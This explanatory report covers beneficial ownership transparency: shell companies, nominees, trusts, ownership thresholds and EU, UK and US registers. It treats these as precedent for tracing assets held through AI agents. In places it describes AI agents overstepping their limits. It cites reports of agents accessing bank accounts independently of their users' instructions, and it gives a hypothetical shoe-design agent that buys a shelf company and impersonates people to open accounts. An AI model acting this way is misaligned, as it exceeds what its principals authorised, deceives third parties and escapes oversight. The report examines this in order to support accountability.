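# Beneficial Ownership Transparency as a Precedent for Tracing Resources Held Through AI Agents

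## What is a beneficial owner, and how can one stay hidden?

A beneficial owner is the human being who ultimately owns or controls a company or asset, even if someone else holds it on paper. Governments have spent decades writing rules to identify that person, because people who want to evade tax, sanctions or the police often hold their property through a company. AI agents may come to be used in the same way. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions such as paying, trading or opening accounts with little direction, and one person can run many at once. If someone held money, crypto-assets, computing accounts and companies through several hundred agents, could a bank, a court or a tax office find out who that person was?

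In October, Bonk (2026) reported in *Unauthorized AI agents are reportedly already accessing US bank accounts* that sources at several banks had described agents acting independently of their users' instructions.

The closest precedent is the shell company, which has no real business of its own and often exists only to hold an asset or a bank account. *Transparency of Asset and Beneficial Ownership Information* (Knobel, 2020), a background paper for a United Nations panel, contrasts companies and other legal vehicles with people. A person takes about nine months to create, usually has some official identification, may need a visa to cross a border, and cannot be merged or split. A founder can create any number of companies, often from abroad, and then merge, split, sell or dissolve them at will.

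Running copies of an AI agent share these properties to a greater degree. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) compares multiplying agents to obscure who is behind an AI's actions with stacking subsidiaries on subsidiaries. It describes starting another copy as "millions of times easier" than manufacturing a corporate identity or stealing a human one. The number is not a measurement, but it is hard to dispute that copying an agent is easier. Companies are a better guide than stolen identities because stealing an identity is always a crime, whereas companies, like agents, are lawful and useful. Governments have had to learn to identify who is behind companies without banning them, and they face the same difficulty with agents.

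### Legal and beneficial ownership

Suppose that company B holds the title to a flat, company A holds all the shares in company B, and Mary holds all the shares in company A. The legal owner of an asset is the person or company named as its holder in the paperwork. The land registry lists company B, so B is the legal owner of the flat. Company A is the legal owner of B's shares. The series of holders between an asset and a human being is called the ownership chain. Here the chain ends with Mary, so she is the beneficial owner of the flat and of both companies.

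To get from the flat to Mary, an investigator needs the land registry's entry, then B's list of shareholders, then A's. Even if all three are accurate, the land registry's entry alone doesn't help the investigator find her. Mary can also sell the flat without changing that entry, by transferring her shares in company A to the buyer, because company B remains the registered holder. Knobel describes the same method with a statue, where the seller avoids capital gains tax by selling the company that holds it.

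Shares are only one route to control. The definition that most countries follow comes from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards. As Berkhout and Fernando (2022), in *Unmasking Control*, a guide for the International Monetary Fund, give it, the beneficial owner is the natural person who ultimately owns or controls a customer, or on whose behalf someone conducts a transaction. It also covers anyone with "ultimate effective control" over a company or trust. If Mary gives her shares to her brother and he goes on doing as she tells him, the share records end with the brother and Mary is still the beneficial owner. A power of attorney or a secret agreement can have the same effect. (Tax treaties use the phrase differently. There it can mean a company, provided that the company is the final recipient of a payment and does not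 simply pass it on.)

### How owners stay out of the record

A shell company can hide an asset's owner without anyone lying, because the asset register records the holder's name and the holder is the company. Honest people also hold assets through companies, to limit their liability or to keep one property separate from the rest of a business. Criminals use shell companies very often. *Concealment of Beneficial Ownership* (2018), by the FATF and the Egmont Group, an association of national financial intelligence units, analysed 106 cases of concealment and lists shell companies as a key feature of such schemes. Front companies, which run a genuine business as cover, appeared less often.

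A shelf company is one that somebody incorporates, leaves dormant and later sells. The buyer can start trading through it immediately. It also helps buyers with something to hide, because its incorporation date suggests an established business and its first directors and shareholders have no connection to whoever now runs it. Where the law requires ownership details only at incorporation, the record still names the original owners after the sale and is no longer accurate.

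An owner can stay hidden behind a nominee, a person or firm that acts as director, shareholder or account holder on someone else's instructions. Mary might pay a clerk to appear as the sole shareholder of company A, under a private agreement that the clerk will vote as she directs and hand over the dividends. The shareholder list is then accurate, because the clerk does hold the shares, but it omits the agreement. The record becomes false only if the clerk is also named on a form that asks for the beneficial owner. Most countries allow nominees, and a foreign firm may want one simply to have a local director. But FATF and Egmont Group found nominees in a large majority of the cases they studied, particularly informal ones such as spouses, children and business associates. Some stood in for people whom a court had banned from being directors.

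Nominees also let an owner split a holding. *Strong on risks, loose on solutions* (2022), a response to an FATF consultation by the campaign group Tax Justice Network, gives the example of John, who holds half the shares in a company through five nominees with 10 per cent each. Many laws count a shareholder as a beneficial owner only above a set percentage, so none of the five attracts attention and John is not identified. Somebody who spread assets over hundreds of AI agents would be using the same method with more and smaller holdings.

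Ownership chains that cross borders are hard to trace because registries are national. If company B is in one country, company A in a second and Mary in a third, each authority sees only one link and must ask the next for help. Any multinational business with foreign subsidiaries has such a chain for ordinary commercial reasons. OECD and IDB's *Building Effective Beneficial Ownership Frameworks* (2024), a toolkit for governments, gives an example of a chain used to evade tax. A fictional Mr Smith evades tax at home through two companies, a limited liability company and a trust in various jurisdictions. He adds a nominee shareholder and some bearer shares, which belong to whoever holds the paper certificate, so a change of owner is not recorded anywhere. Knobel points out that a single secretive link is enough to defeat the search, however open the other countries are.

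Trusts can hide people even more effectively, because they have no owner in the usual sense. A settlor hands property to a trustee, who holds the legal title and manages the property for the beneficiaries. Knobel traces the arrangement to medieval England, where a man leaving for war could put his land in another person's name to provide for his wife and children. The term "beneficial ownership" comes from there. Families still use trusts to provide for relatives who cannot manage money. If a trustee holds the shares in company A, the shareholder list names the trustee, and the deed that names the beneficiaries may not appear in any register.

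It is unclear how often criminals use trusts. *The Puppet Masters*, a 2011 study by the Stolen Asset Recovery Initiative that Knobel summarises, counted 817 legal vehicles in 150 corruption cases. Of these, 72 per cent were companies and 5 per cent were trusts. Investigators told the study's researchers that the figure for trusts was too low because they seldom make trusts a priority, given how much of an obstacle trusts are.

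In circular ownership the chain has no end. If company A owns all of company B, and company B owns all of company A, both shareholder lists are complete and no human being is on either. Whoever appoints the directors or can sign for the bank account runs the pair. A loop can also make a large owner look small. Let Mary hold 10 per cent of company A and company B the other 90 per cent, while A owns the whole of B. On the list she is a minor shareholder. But B's 90 per cent belongs in turn to A, and so to A's own shareholders in the same proportions. Her true share *m* is therefore her direct 10 per cent plus the same share *m* of the remaining 90:

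*m* = 0.10 + 0.90*m*, which gives *m* = 1.

Everything in both companies is hers. Business groups can hold shares in one another for lawful reasons, to seal an alliance or fend off a takeover, but it is harder to think of an honest reason for a loop with no outside shareholder.

In practice, people combine these devices. In most of the cases that FATF and the Egmont Group studied, the beneficial owner also kept some direct control over the assets, and control was wholly indirect in only a limited number. An owner who still gives orders or spends the money can leave traces outside the ownership records for investigators to follow.

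### Why states want the name

A court can fine a company but cannot imprison it. If the police can establish only that one company owns another, no individual is held responsible for the offence. Knobel therefore describes beneficial ownership information as a way to "anchor" companies to the limits of a natural person.

The most familiar use of ownership information is in tax. An authority that knows what someone owns can compare it with what that person declares, and notice when a resident poses as a foreign investor to claim a tax break. In corruption cases, knowing the owner often shows that seemingly unrelated parties are controlled by the same person. U4, an anti-corruption resource centre, cites a US Government Accountability Office review of 32 defence procurement cases, in some of which one owner had used several companies to fake competition and raise the price. A bidder could do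 the same with multiple AI agents.

Sanctions fail when the beneficial owner's name is unknown, because a sanctioned person can buy through someone else. Knobel recounts how US authorities found that front companies were hiding a stake held by Bank Melli, an Iranian bank under US sanctions, in a $500 million-plus, 36-storey office tower on Fifth Avenue in New York. Iran's central bank held $2.8 billion in US securities through an intermediary in Luxembourg.

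The owner's name also matters for recovering stolen property, since a conviction alone does not return the money. After officials and their associates looted the Malaysian state fund 1MDB, investigators used ownership information to recover assets worth about $270 million, according to U4. U4 also describes a British case similar to Mary's, in which a company held expensive London property. Investigators could meet the conditions for the country's first unexplained wealth order only after an overseas territory or Crown dependency confirmed who was behind the company. Such an order lets authorities freeze assets that the owner's known income cannot explain.

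### Where someone can ask for it

An owner can do little with a company without dealing with other people, and each dealing gives them a chance to ask for the owner's name. Three of these dealings matter most.

The earliest intermediary is the company formation agent, a business that sets up and sells companies for clients. It deals with the owner, or often only with someone who speaks for the owner, before the company exists. FATF and the Egmont Group found that these firms tend to act on the orders of a client or another professional, frequently in another country, so the name in the file may be that of a foreign lawyer. In the same study, they judged about half of the professional intermediaries in their cases complicit, and just four of them had reported a suspicion to the authorities. All four worked in countries that apply anti-money-laundering rules to these professions. Four is too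 few to prove much, but the pattern fits the view that unregulated professionals do not volunteer what they know.

Banks, crypto exchanges, lawyers and formation agents are gatekeepers, which means the law requires them to identify their customers and the beneficial owners of corporate customers. Some countries still exempt lawyers and formation agents. Banks can also see money move, so they can notice when a company's payments make no sense for its supposed owner. Investigators in many of the FATF and Egmont cases called bank records invaluable. But a bank knows only its own customers, and some property, such as cash, jewellery and art, can be held without an account.

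The last of these is the state's ownership register, an official record of beneficial owners as distinct from a list of shareholders. Sometimes looking up a company in the register is enough to find its owner. U4 describes how British investigators matched the recipient of a consignment of smuggled glass eels to a company, looked the company up, and found that the trafficker, who had apparently made little effort to hide, owned 80 per cent of it. But a register that nobody checks accumulates bad data. *Beneficial Ownership Verification* (Knobel, 2021) reports more than 300,000 companies claiming to have no beneficial owner, over 400 circular ownership structures, and 500 ways of writing "British".

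Someone can start another AI agent without using a formation agent or filing anything with a company register. Of the formation agent, the register and the bank, only the bank, or whoever else provides the AI agent's account, can still ask who the beneficial owner is.

### Agents, principals and controllers

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei et al., 2025) defines AI agents by their ability to plan and carry out actions in settings nobody has specified in advance, for example by phoning a business or ordering from an online shop. For tracing, the relevant unit is usually the agent instance, one running copy with its own history, memory and tools, working for a particular user. Three hundred instances of the same model may serve three hundred people or one, and counting them does not show which. Computer scientists call the hostile version a Sybil attack, in which one person invents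 many identities to undermine a system such as an online vote.

Lawyers use "agent" in a narrower sense. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) quotes the American definition, under which agency arises when one person, the principal, agrees that another shall act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the other consents. Software does not consent to anything, and Chan and colleagues note that AI agents are not legal entities. An AI agent therefore cannot legally own a flat or a bank balance, though it may have full use of both. The word "principal" still applies to the person or organisation on whose behalf an AI agent acts.

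The controller is whoever actually decides how the assets are used, whether or not that person is recorded as doing so. Usually the controller is the principal. If Mary directs three hundred agents, each operating an account in the name of a different shell company, the companies are the legal owners and Mary is the principal, controller and beneficial owner. If a thief then takes over the agents' passwords, the thief becomes the controller, even though every contract still identifies Mary.

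The roles might also separate with no thief involved. *AI, human accountability and company ownership* (Knobel, ACAMS Today, 2025) describes a hypothetical agent instructed to design the most appealing shoe. The agent decides to test the design by selling the shoes, buys a shelf company to do so, and impersonates people to open bank accounts. The principal, who asked for a shoe design, may not know that the company exists, and it is unclear whether any human controls it.

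## How does the law decide who controls a company?

Whether anybody controls the company that the shoe-designing agent bought depends on what the law counts as control. Most countries start with FATF's definition of a beneficial owner, which covers the people who ultimately own or control a company and has separate rules for trusts. The word "ultimately" includes people who own the company through a chain of ownership or control it indirectly. A company can have several beneficial owners, but each must be a human being, so neither a parent company nor an AI agent can qualify. The OECD and IDB explain control as the ability to make a company's relevant decisions and impose them.

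A trust's beneficial owners include the settlor, the trustee, the beneficiaries and any protector (someone who oversees the trustee), however little influence they have, as well as anyone else who has effective control. A company's beneficial owners are harder to define because a large company may have thousands of shareholders, most of whom decide nothing.

### The three-step test

FATF therefore gives banks a procedure for identifying who controls a company, which companies and registers also follow. A bank starts by looking for any natural person with a controlling ownership interest. Countries may define that interest as a minimum percentage of the shares, which FATF says can be no higher than 25%. If nobody holds enough shares, or if the bank doubts that the person holding them is the real owner, it looks for people who control the company by other means. If it still finds nobody, it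 identifies the senior managing official, such as the chief executive.

FATF's *Guidance on Beneficial Ownership for Legal Persons*, published in March 2023, gives examples of control by other means. A founder may keep a small class of shares with extra votes, or the right to appoint most of the senior management. A lender may hold debt that converts into voting shares, although an ordinary bank loan rarely amounts to control. Someone may also influence the company through relatives or close associates, which FATF accepts is hard for a registry to detect if it only collects forms.

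A worked example from Berkhout and Fernando shows why both ownership and control matter. Three companies, a Mr S and a Ms R each hold 20 per cent of a company's shares. A Mr Q is not on the shareholder list, but he owns all of one of the three companies, 80 per cent of another and 10 per cent of the third, which gives him an indirect holding of 38 per cent (20 + 16 + 2). Ms R also has an indirect holding, which brings her total to 24 per cent, just under a 25 per cent threshold. Mr Q's percentage is enough to identify him, but it understates his position because Ms R is his daughter and his nominee. With her shares, he has 62 per cent.

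The order of the steps can matter. In an example from OECD and IDB, Ms S owns 90 per cent of a company through three other companies, while Mr H owns 10 per cent, serves as its director and can veto any decision about running the business. A bank that stopped after finding Ms S would miss him. OECD and IDB say his role ought to make the bank doubt that she is the only beneficial owner and look for other means of control, but this depends on the bank noticing his role. Some countries avoid the problem by looking for ownership and control at the same time.

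### European and American wording

The European Union's 2024 anti-money-laundering regulation, most of which applies from 10 July 2027, uses this parallel approach. A person has an ownership interest if they hold "25 % or more" of a company's shares, votes or other ownership rights, including rights to its profits or to what is left when it closes. Control is "the possibility to exercise, directly or indirectly, significant influence and impose relevant decisions". A person who could replace most of the board therefore has control even if they have never done so. The regulation also lists vetoes attached to shares, decisions about distributing profits, family relationships and informal nominee arrangements as possible means of control.

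In the United States, the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 covers any individual who "exercises substantial control" over a company or "owns or controls not less than 25 percent" of it. Under the Treasury's rule, people with substantial control include senior officers, anyone who can appoint or remove a senior officer or most of the board, and anyone who directs important decisions or has substantial influence over them. The rule also has a catch-all for any other form of substantial control. The government has since exempted American companies from reporting.

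The two laws differ most over managers. The American rule automatically treats a chief executive as a beneficial owner, even one with no shares, whereas in Europe the job alone is not enough. The American rule also covers people with "substantial influence" over the board's decisions, which might include an outside adviser whose advice the board usually follows. The European definition would cover that adviser only if they could impose decisions on the board.

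Knobel notes in *Beneficial ownership definitions* that Britain and the earlier EU rules set the threshold at "more than 25 per cent". The new EU wording is "25 per cent or more". If four people each own a quarter of a company, they meet only the new EU test. Equal owners now stay below the EU threshold only if there are at least five of them.

Knobel thinks there is nothing special about the 25 per cent threshold. In Knobel's example, Paul owns 30 per cent of a company and Mary owns 70. Both count as beneficial owners, though Mary wins every vote and Paul, on this view, has no control. That slightly overstates the point. A British company needs 75 per cent of the votes to change its articles of association, so anyone with more than 25 per cent can block a change, even if, like Paul, they can't pass anything alone. The British threshold therefore marks a real power to block some decisions,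 though a company's articles or another country's law may set that power at a different percentage.

### Why multiplying percentages can miss someone

Suppose that P owns 60 per cent of company A, that A owns 40 per cent of company B, and that many small investors hold the rest of B. To find P's share of B, multiply along the chain:

0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24.

So P has 24 per cent of B, just below a 25 per cent threshold. That figure is about right as a measure of P's claim on B's profits, but it understates P's power. A casts its 40 per cent as a single block at B's shareholder meetings, and P decides how A votes because it holds a majority of A. A's other shareholders have an indirect claim to 16 per cent of B's profits but no say in that vote.

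The European regulation normally requires multiplying stakes in this way and adding the results from different chains. But when control and ownership occur at different levels of a chain, anyone who controls a company with a direct ownership interest in B is a beneficial owner of B. P controls A because P's stake meets the regulation's threshold for control through ownership, which is 50 per cent plus one share, and A's 40 per cent of B is above the 25 per cent line. P is therefore a beneficial owner of B, even though 40 per cent may not be enough to control B. The American wording should lead to the same result, since it includes anyone who "owns or controls" a quarter of the company and P controls all of A's shares in B.

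Longer chains widen the gap between the share a person owns and the share they control. Suppose P owns 51 per cent of one company, which owns 51 per cent of a second, which owns 51 per cent of a third, which owns 40 per cent of B. P's share of B by multiplication is 0.51 × 0.51 × 0.51 × 0.40, or about 5 per cent, yet P still directs the whole 40 per cent block. A country that only multiplied shares would have to lower its threshold to 5 per cent to find P, and adding another 51 per cent holding to the chain would take P's share below that threshold too.

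Reversing the two percentages gives a different problem. OECD and IDB describe a Mr V who owns 40 per cent of a company that owns 60 per cent of another. His share of the second company is also 24 per cent, but he controls neither company, because somebody else owns the other 60 per cent of the first. OECD and IDB count him only because his wife owns 5 per cent of the second company directly, which brings their combined share to 29 per cent. Under the European regulation he would be a beneficial owner even without his wife's shares, because he has an ownership interest in a company that controls the other. The regulation therefore overstates both his power and his share of the profits. Including too many people is probably better than missing some, since an investigator can rule out a surplus name more easily than find a missing one.

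### Five nominees and a deciding vote

John, who split his half of a company among five nominees, could hide ownership of the whole company in the same way, because each nominee would hold 20 per cent, which is still below the 25 per cent threshold. Under FATF's definitions, a nominee shareholder is never a beneficial owner on the basis of shares held as a nominee, so the law would treat John, who gives the instructions, as holding 100 per cent. The European regulation also requires nominees to tell the company whom they act for, and requires the company to report this to the central register. But a bank or registry can add the five holdings together only if it knows that the holders are nominees. In another of OECD and IDB's examples, three investors with 10, 18 and 18.75 per cent disclosed an agreement to act together, so their shares could be added up to 46.75 per cent and all three counted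 as beneficial owners.

A lower threshold makes splitting shares among holders more work but does not prevent it. FATF points out that at 20 per cent all five holders would count, but a company with six shareholders could again have none who reach the threshold. The owner needs 11 equal holders to stay below 10 per cent and 21 to stay below 5 per cent. The European Commission may lower the threshold for high-risk kinds of company, normally to 15 per cent or less, and seven equal holders are enough to stay below 15 per cent. Each extra nominee is another person the owner must recruit, pay and trust. A lower threshold would be much less of an obstacle to someone who could use shell companies run by AI agents as the holders, provided that nobody traced the shells to the same person.

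Knobel would abolish the threshold, so that anyone with even one share would count as a beneficial owner. Argentina, Botswana, Ecuador and Saudi Arabia already had such a rule by 2020. This rule would put all five nominees on the register. All five entries would be wrong, but an investigator would have five people to question instead of none.

Ownership percentages can also mislead when everyone reports their shares honestly. In September 2026 Knobel gave the example of a company in which two shareholders own 49.5 per cent each and a third owns 1 per cent. No shareholder has a majority alone, but any two have one together, so the third decides the outcome when the other two disagree. A 25 per cent test identifies the two large shareholders but misses the third.

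Knobel concludes that the smallest shareholder would have control, which is true in a limited sense. When the two large shareholders disagree, the holder of 1 per cent can choose between their proposals but cannot impose a third, and has no influence once they agree. The European definition requires the ability to impose decisions, and a lawyer could argue either way about whether this shareholder meets it. A registry would have trouble detecting this situation, because the share register would be identical whether or not the two large shareholders agreed.

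### Why the record can name a manager who owns nothing

If a bank finds no large shareholder and no other controller, the last step of FATF's test is to identify a senior manager. This gives the authorities someone to question who should know how the company works. A bank may reach this step for legitimate reasons, such as a company having so many small shareholders that nobody controls it, or a legal entity having no owners because of its form.

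Under FATF's definition, identifying the manager does not change who the beneficial owner is, and the bank should record that the person holds a managerial position. OECD and IDB reproduce FATF's wording, but in their own summary of the procedure the manager is identified "as the beneficial owner". Anyone who later reads an entry recorded that way may mistake an employee for the owner.

The European regulation is firmer, stating that senior managers reported in this way "are not the beneficial owners". A company that has no beneficial owner, or cannot determine one, must declare this, explain why, and give its managers' details separately. It must still search for its owners when the information is hard to get. Transparency International EU's *European Union's regulatory legislative framework on beneficial ownership* (2026) describes a matching duty for banks. A bank that identifies no beneficial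 owner must record this, then identify the managers and verify who they are. If the checks might alert the customer to the bank's doubts, the bank skips them and records the steps it has taken.

Even with honest labels, the fallback helps an owner who wants to hide. The owner behind the five nominees can also hire a director, and if nobody discovers the arrangement, the file will list a real manager with a valid passport and no stake in the company. Knobel therefore argues that authorities should treat companies claiming to have no beneficial owner as high-risk and investigate all their shareholders.

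### Should receiving the money count?

Control is hard to prove when someone gives orders in private. It may be easier to show who benefits. Suppose Mary lives rent-free in a flat owned by a company. Her brother holds all the shares, and no document connects her to the company. Nobody can show that she directs her brother, but she obviously benefits from the flat.

Investors can also use a financial contract called an equity swap to receive the gains on a company's shares without owning them or having any votes. Knobel gives another example from China, where the law restricts foreign ownership in industries such as internet platforms. Foreign investors set up a second company that signs contracts with the restricted one. A power of attorney gives the second company the shareholders' votes, and service fees can transfer all the restricted company's pre-tax income to it. The power of attorney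 ought to satisfy a control test if anyone sees it, but the equity swap might not, because the investor may have no power over the company.

For these reasons, Tax Justice Network's *Glossary Proposals to reform Recommendation 25* (2022) would add to FATF's definition anyone who "obtains or may obtain a benefit" from a company. FATF has not adopted the change for companies. Its guidance treats benefit as a clue. Someone who uses or enjoys a company's assets may deserve further investigation if they are in a position to control the company. The OECD and IDB list the same conduct as an example of control. The European regulation includes a right to a quarter of the profits, but this helps only if the right exists and someone can find it.

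Under Colombia's tax code, as amended in 2021, a natural person counts as a beneficial owner if they hold 5 per cent or more of a company's capital or votes, or if they benefit from 5 per cent or more of its assets, returns or profits. Benefit alone is enough, so Mary could qualify through her use of the flat, without proof that her brother obeys her. The same test might help with a company run by software, where money can reach a person who gives no orders.

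The objection is that nearly everyone who deals with a company benefits from it. Employees receive wages, landlords receive rent and suppliers make a profit, and the words "may obtain" would include people who have not yet received anything. A register that listed them all would expose many private arrangements and could make the owner hard to find among the names. Colombia's 5 per cent threshold excludes most minor recipients, but like any threshold it can be avoided, because an owner can divide the profits equally among 21 people so that each receives less than 5 per cent.

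Knobel accepts that wide disclosure may seem excessive, but compares it to airport security, which screens every passenger although almost none are terrorists. Wide disclosure could also reveal someone who owns no shares but is repeatedly connected to apparently unrelated companies. Most businesses would have no extra work, since close to 80 per cent of British companies are owned either directly by a person or through just one other company. The airport comparison is weaker than it looks, because an airport has staff to check the bags. Knobel concedes that authorities would have to understand the contracts they received, and a registry that cannot tell a supplier's ordinary fee from a disguised dividend would gain little from collecting both.

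## What must countries record about company owners, and who may see it?

A definition of control is useful only if someone must record the owner's name, keep it current and show it to investigators on request. FATF sets minimum duties of this kind in Recommendation 24 for companies, which it tightened in March 2022, and Recommendation 25 for trusts, which it tightened in February 2023.

### What FATF asks of countries

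According to FATF's *Public Statement on revisions to R.24* (2022), the revised Recommendation 24 requires countries to collect the same ownership information in more than one place. Each company must identify its beneficial owners and tell the authorities promptly when asked. A public body must also hold the information in an ownership register, unless the country has an "alternative mechanism" that also gives the authorities efficient access. Countries add other sources as needed, such as the customer files of banks and lawyers. Investigators can compare these sources. A hidden owner who runs a company can have it file any name, but the bank may have a different name on its forms, which gives investigators a lead.

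The information must be adequate (enough to identify the person), accurate (verified), and up to date. FATF suggests a month as a reasonable time for recording a change. Countries must ban new bearer shares and convert or immobilise existing ones. They must also prohibit nominees, license them, or make them disclose whom they act for. Officials who award public contracts must be able to see who owns the bidders. A country must also address the risks from foreign companies with sufficient links to it, since an owner could otherwise avoid its rules by incorporating abroad.

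The non-profit Open Ownership, in *FATF recommendation 24*, objected that this falls short of a clear duty to keep a register. It doubted that a country could give procurement officials ownership data without first collecting it centrally. It also noted that the consultation draft had asked countries to "consider" public access, but that FATF's announcement did not mention it. FATF lets each government decide whether to give the public access.

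A trust has no shareholder list, so Recommendation 25 places the main duty on the trustee. The trustee must hold the names of the trust's other beneficial owners and must tell a bank when acting as trustee. Authorities need access to this information, which a country may provide through a central register of trusts or by other means. The standard also covers arrangements that function like trusts. FIAU's *FATF Guidance on Beneficial Ownership and Transparency of Legal Arrangements* (2024), a notice from Malta's financial intelligence unit, lists the *fiducie*, the *fideicomiso*, the *waqf* and certain kinds of *Treuhand*.

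FATF's recommendations are not law until a country enacts them, and FATF cannot fine a government that does not. Instead, it relies on evaluations, in which assessors from other countries judge whether a country's rules meet the recommendations and whether they work. FATF (2026) now gives each country it evaluates a list of key actions to complete within three years. A country with strategic deficiencies can go on the grey list, formally called "jurisdictions under increased monitoring". Its government then commits to an action plan with deadlines, and the country leaves the list after completing the plan and passing an on-site visit. In June 2026 FATF added Iraq and Bosnia and Herzegovina to the grey list and removed Algeria and Namibia. It keeps a separate black list for the most serious cases.

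Much of the pressure comes from banks, which tend to ask more questions of customers from a listed country or avoid them. This gives finance ministries a strong reason to comply, particularly in small economies that depend on foreign banks. But the list is based on a country's whole system for preventing money laundering, so a government can do badly on company ownership and still stay off the list. When FATF revised Recommendation 24, it acknowledged that its evaluations had found countries generally ineffective at preventing the misuse of companies.

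### Britain's public register

Britain has required companies to declare their beneficial owners, known in law as "people with significant control", since 2016. A company must take reasonable steps to find out who these people are, and they must answer its questions. The company then files their details with Companies House, the government registrar, which publishes them free online. The published details include each person's name, month and year of birth, nationality, country of residence, correspondence address and a band for the size of the holding, such as more than 25 but not more than 50 per cent. Companies House withholds home addresses and full dates of birth, and it can also protect the details of someone who faces a serious risk of violence or intimidation.

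For years Companies House accepted almost any filing that was in the right form. The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 gave it the power, from March 2024, to query and reject filings, and also made identity checks compulsory. Since 18 November 2025 new directors and new controllers have had to prove who they are, and people already on the register had a transition year to do the same. They can do this online with a photograph and a passport or driving licence, or through an accountant, solicitor or formation agent authorised by Companies House.

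This makes it much harder to register a company in an invented name, but it does not establish that the person who passes the check controls anything. The clerk who stands in for Mary can pass it with a real face and a real passport. The check does increase the clerk's risk, because the police can now find the clerk. Filing false information without a reasonable excuse is an offence punishable by a fine, and anyone who does it knowingly can go to prison for up to two years. The clerk therefore has more reason to refuse Mary or to charge her more. Someone using an AI agent to set up a British company would also need a human willing to take the check.

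### The European Union's registers

EU directives take effect through national legislation, so each member state has its own register and procedures. Here too, the company files the information. The rules on checking it have become stricter. The 2015 directive required the information to be adequate, accurate and current. The 2018 directive required gatekeepers to report any discrepancy between the register and what they knew about a customer. Under the 2024 directive, the bodies that run the registers must verify entries and compare them with sanctions lists, and they may inspect a company's premises. The penalty for a false entry varies by country, because EU law requires only that penalties be effective, proportionate and dissuasive.

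Knobel sees a weakness in ownership registers of every design, because owners can control a company, vote and collect dividends without being listed. They lose nothing by staying out unless the authorities impose a penalty. Land buyers, by contrast, want their registry entry to be right because it protects their title. In a September 2026 article, Knobel suggests making registration a condition of voting and receiving dividends. Knobel also proposes making shareholders liable for a company's debts in proportion to their holdings, with beneficial owners liable where the shareholder is an insolvent company. Creditors would then need to know who the owners were.

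Few governments are likely to abandon limited liability to improve a register. The condition on votes and dividends would be easier to adopt, though a registered nominee could still vote and collect dividends on the owner's behalf.

In Britain and the EU, the police and tax authorities can consult the register, and gatekeepers can use it to check their customers. The dispute in Europe has been over who else should have access.

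### How public access opened and closed

The 2015 directive admitted members of the public only if they could show a "legitimate interest". In 2018 the EU dropped that condition for companies and required every member state to open its register to anyone. Lawmakers argued, in reasons quoted by the Court of Justice of the European Union in *WM v Luxembourg Business Registers* (2022), that journalists and civil society groups would be able to scrutinise the entries, and that owners would behave better if anyone dealing with a company could find out who was behind it. Banks and foreign authorities would also get the information faster. Countries could exempt owners at disproportionate risk of crimes such as fraud, kidnapping or blackmail, and could make readers register online and pay a fee.

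In November 2022 the Court of Justice declared the 2018 provision invalid in two cases from Luxembourg. WM, the beneficial owner of a property company, and Sovim, a company, had each asked the register to keep ownership details from the public, and the register had refused.

The Court applied the usual test for a measure that interferes with a fundamental right, asking whether it pursued a legitimate aim, could help achieve that aim, went no further than strictly necessary and struck a fair balance. According to eucrim's *CJEU*, a report in a European criminal law journal, the Court found that public access met the first two requirements, because preventing money laundering is important enough to justify even a serious interference and openness can contribute to it. But the Court found that public access was not strictly necessary, because the EU already had a less intrusive rule from 2015.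 The difficulty of defining a legitimate interest did not justify giving everyone access.

The comparison with the 2015 rule largely decided the case. The Court of Justice of the European Union compared public access with access for journalists, campaigners and others who could give a reason, so it counted only the additional benefit. If it had compared public access with secrecy, it would have had to count all the benefits of outside scrutiny. The Court explained in *Anti-money-laundering directive* (2022) that any additional benefit could not offset the much greater intrusion. That benefit is hard to demonstrate because it includes crimes that publicity deters and discoveries by people who did not know in advance what they were looking for.

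Mondaq's *Register of beneficial owners access to the general public considered as invalid* reports that Luxembourg suspended access for both professionals and the general public on the day of the judgment. The Netherlands also moved to restrict its register. By September 2026, most EU countries had curtailed access, according to Boffa's *ECJ rules Latvian shareholder register breaches GDPR*. Some of Britain's offshore territories dropped their plans to open registers (Tax Justice Network, 2026).

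The Court then had to decide whether access limited to people with a legitimate interest was lawful, in a case brought by several Italian trust companies. These companies offer a service called a *mandato fiduciario*, under which a client keeps ownership of property while the company administers it in its own name. Italy treated these mandates as similar to trusts, so the companies had to report the beneficial owners, and outsiders with such an interest could apply to see the names.

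The companies lost on most points. On 21 May 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union, in *Anti-money laundering* (2026), confirmed that legitimate-interest access is compatible with the rights to privacy and data protection. Kanstinger (2026), in *ECJ*, explains that the judges regarded outside scrutiny as additional oversight that can help expose suspicious arrangements. The judges also rejected the argument that a mandate cannot resemble a trust because it does not transfer ownership, since a mandate can conceal the beneficial owner just as well. The companies did win a safeguard for owners at risk. Italian chambers of commerce decide whether such an owner may stay hidden, and if they refuse, a court must now be able to block disclosure while it considers the owner's challenge.

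Another judgment on the same day concerned people under sanctions who had put assets into discretionary trusts. Tax Justice Network considers it the more important of the two. The Court held that trust assets can still count as belonging to, or controlled by, a settlor or beneficiary who has the power to use them or to influence the trustee's decisions. Authorities may infer this from circumstances, such as a needlessly complex structure or a company that appeared shortly before the sanctions. Investigators may therefore be able to establish control without a document that records it, which would help with assets that someone directs through AI agents.

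On 3 September 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union extended its 2022 reasoning from beneficial owners to ordinary shareholders. Seventeen minority shareholders of a Latvian public limited company had complained to Latvia's constitutional court about a law that put the company's whole shareholder list online. According to the Court's summary of the judgment, *EU law does not require the disclosure of information relating to all* (2026), Latvia disclosed each person's name, personal identification number, identity document number, contact address and email address, and the number and nominal value of their shares. Anyone could download the data in bulk without giving a name.

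The Court considered each of Latvia's three aims. It held that publishing the names of minority shareholders did not help protect people who deal with the company. Knobel strongly opposes the judgment but accepts that a limited company pays its debts only from its own assets, so a creditor has little reason to care who the shareholders are. The Court considered access for people with a legitimate interest sufficient for preventing money laundering. It added that Latvia could enforce sanctions by disclosing only shareholders whose names are on a sanctions list. That would miss a sanctioned person who holds shares through a nominee.

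The Financial Transparency Coalition's *Public Access to Shareholder Registries in Europe Is Under Threat* (2026), written before the judgment, describes access in Latvia differently, as requiring a login and a fee of 5 to 25 euros. A login requirement alone would probably not have saved the law, because the Court had ruled in 2022 that the option of requiring online registration was not enough to protect owners.

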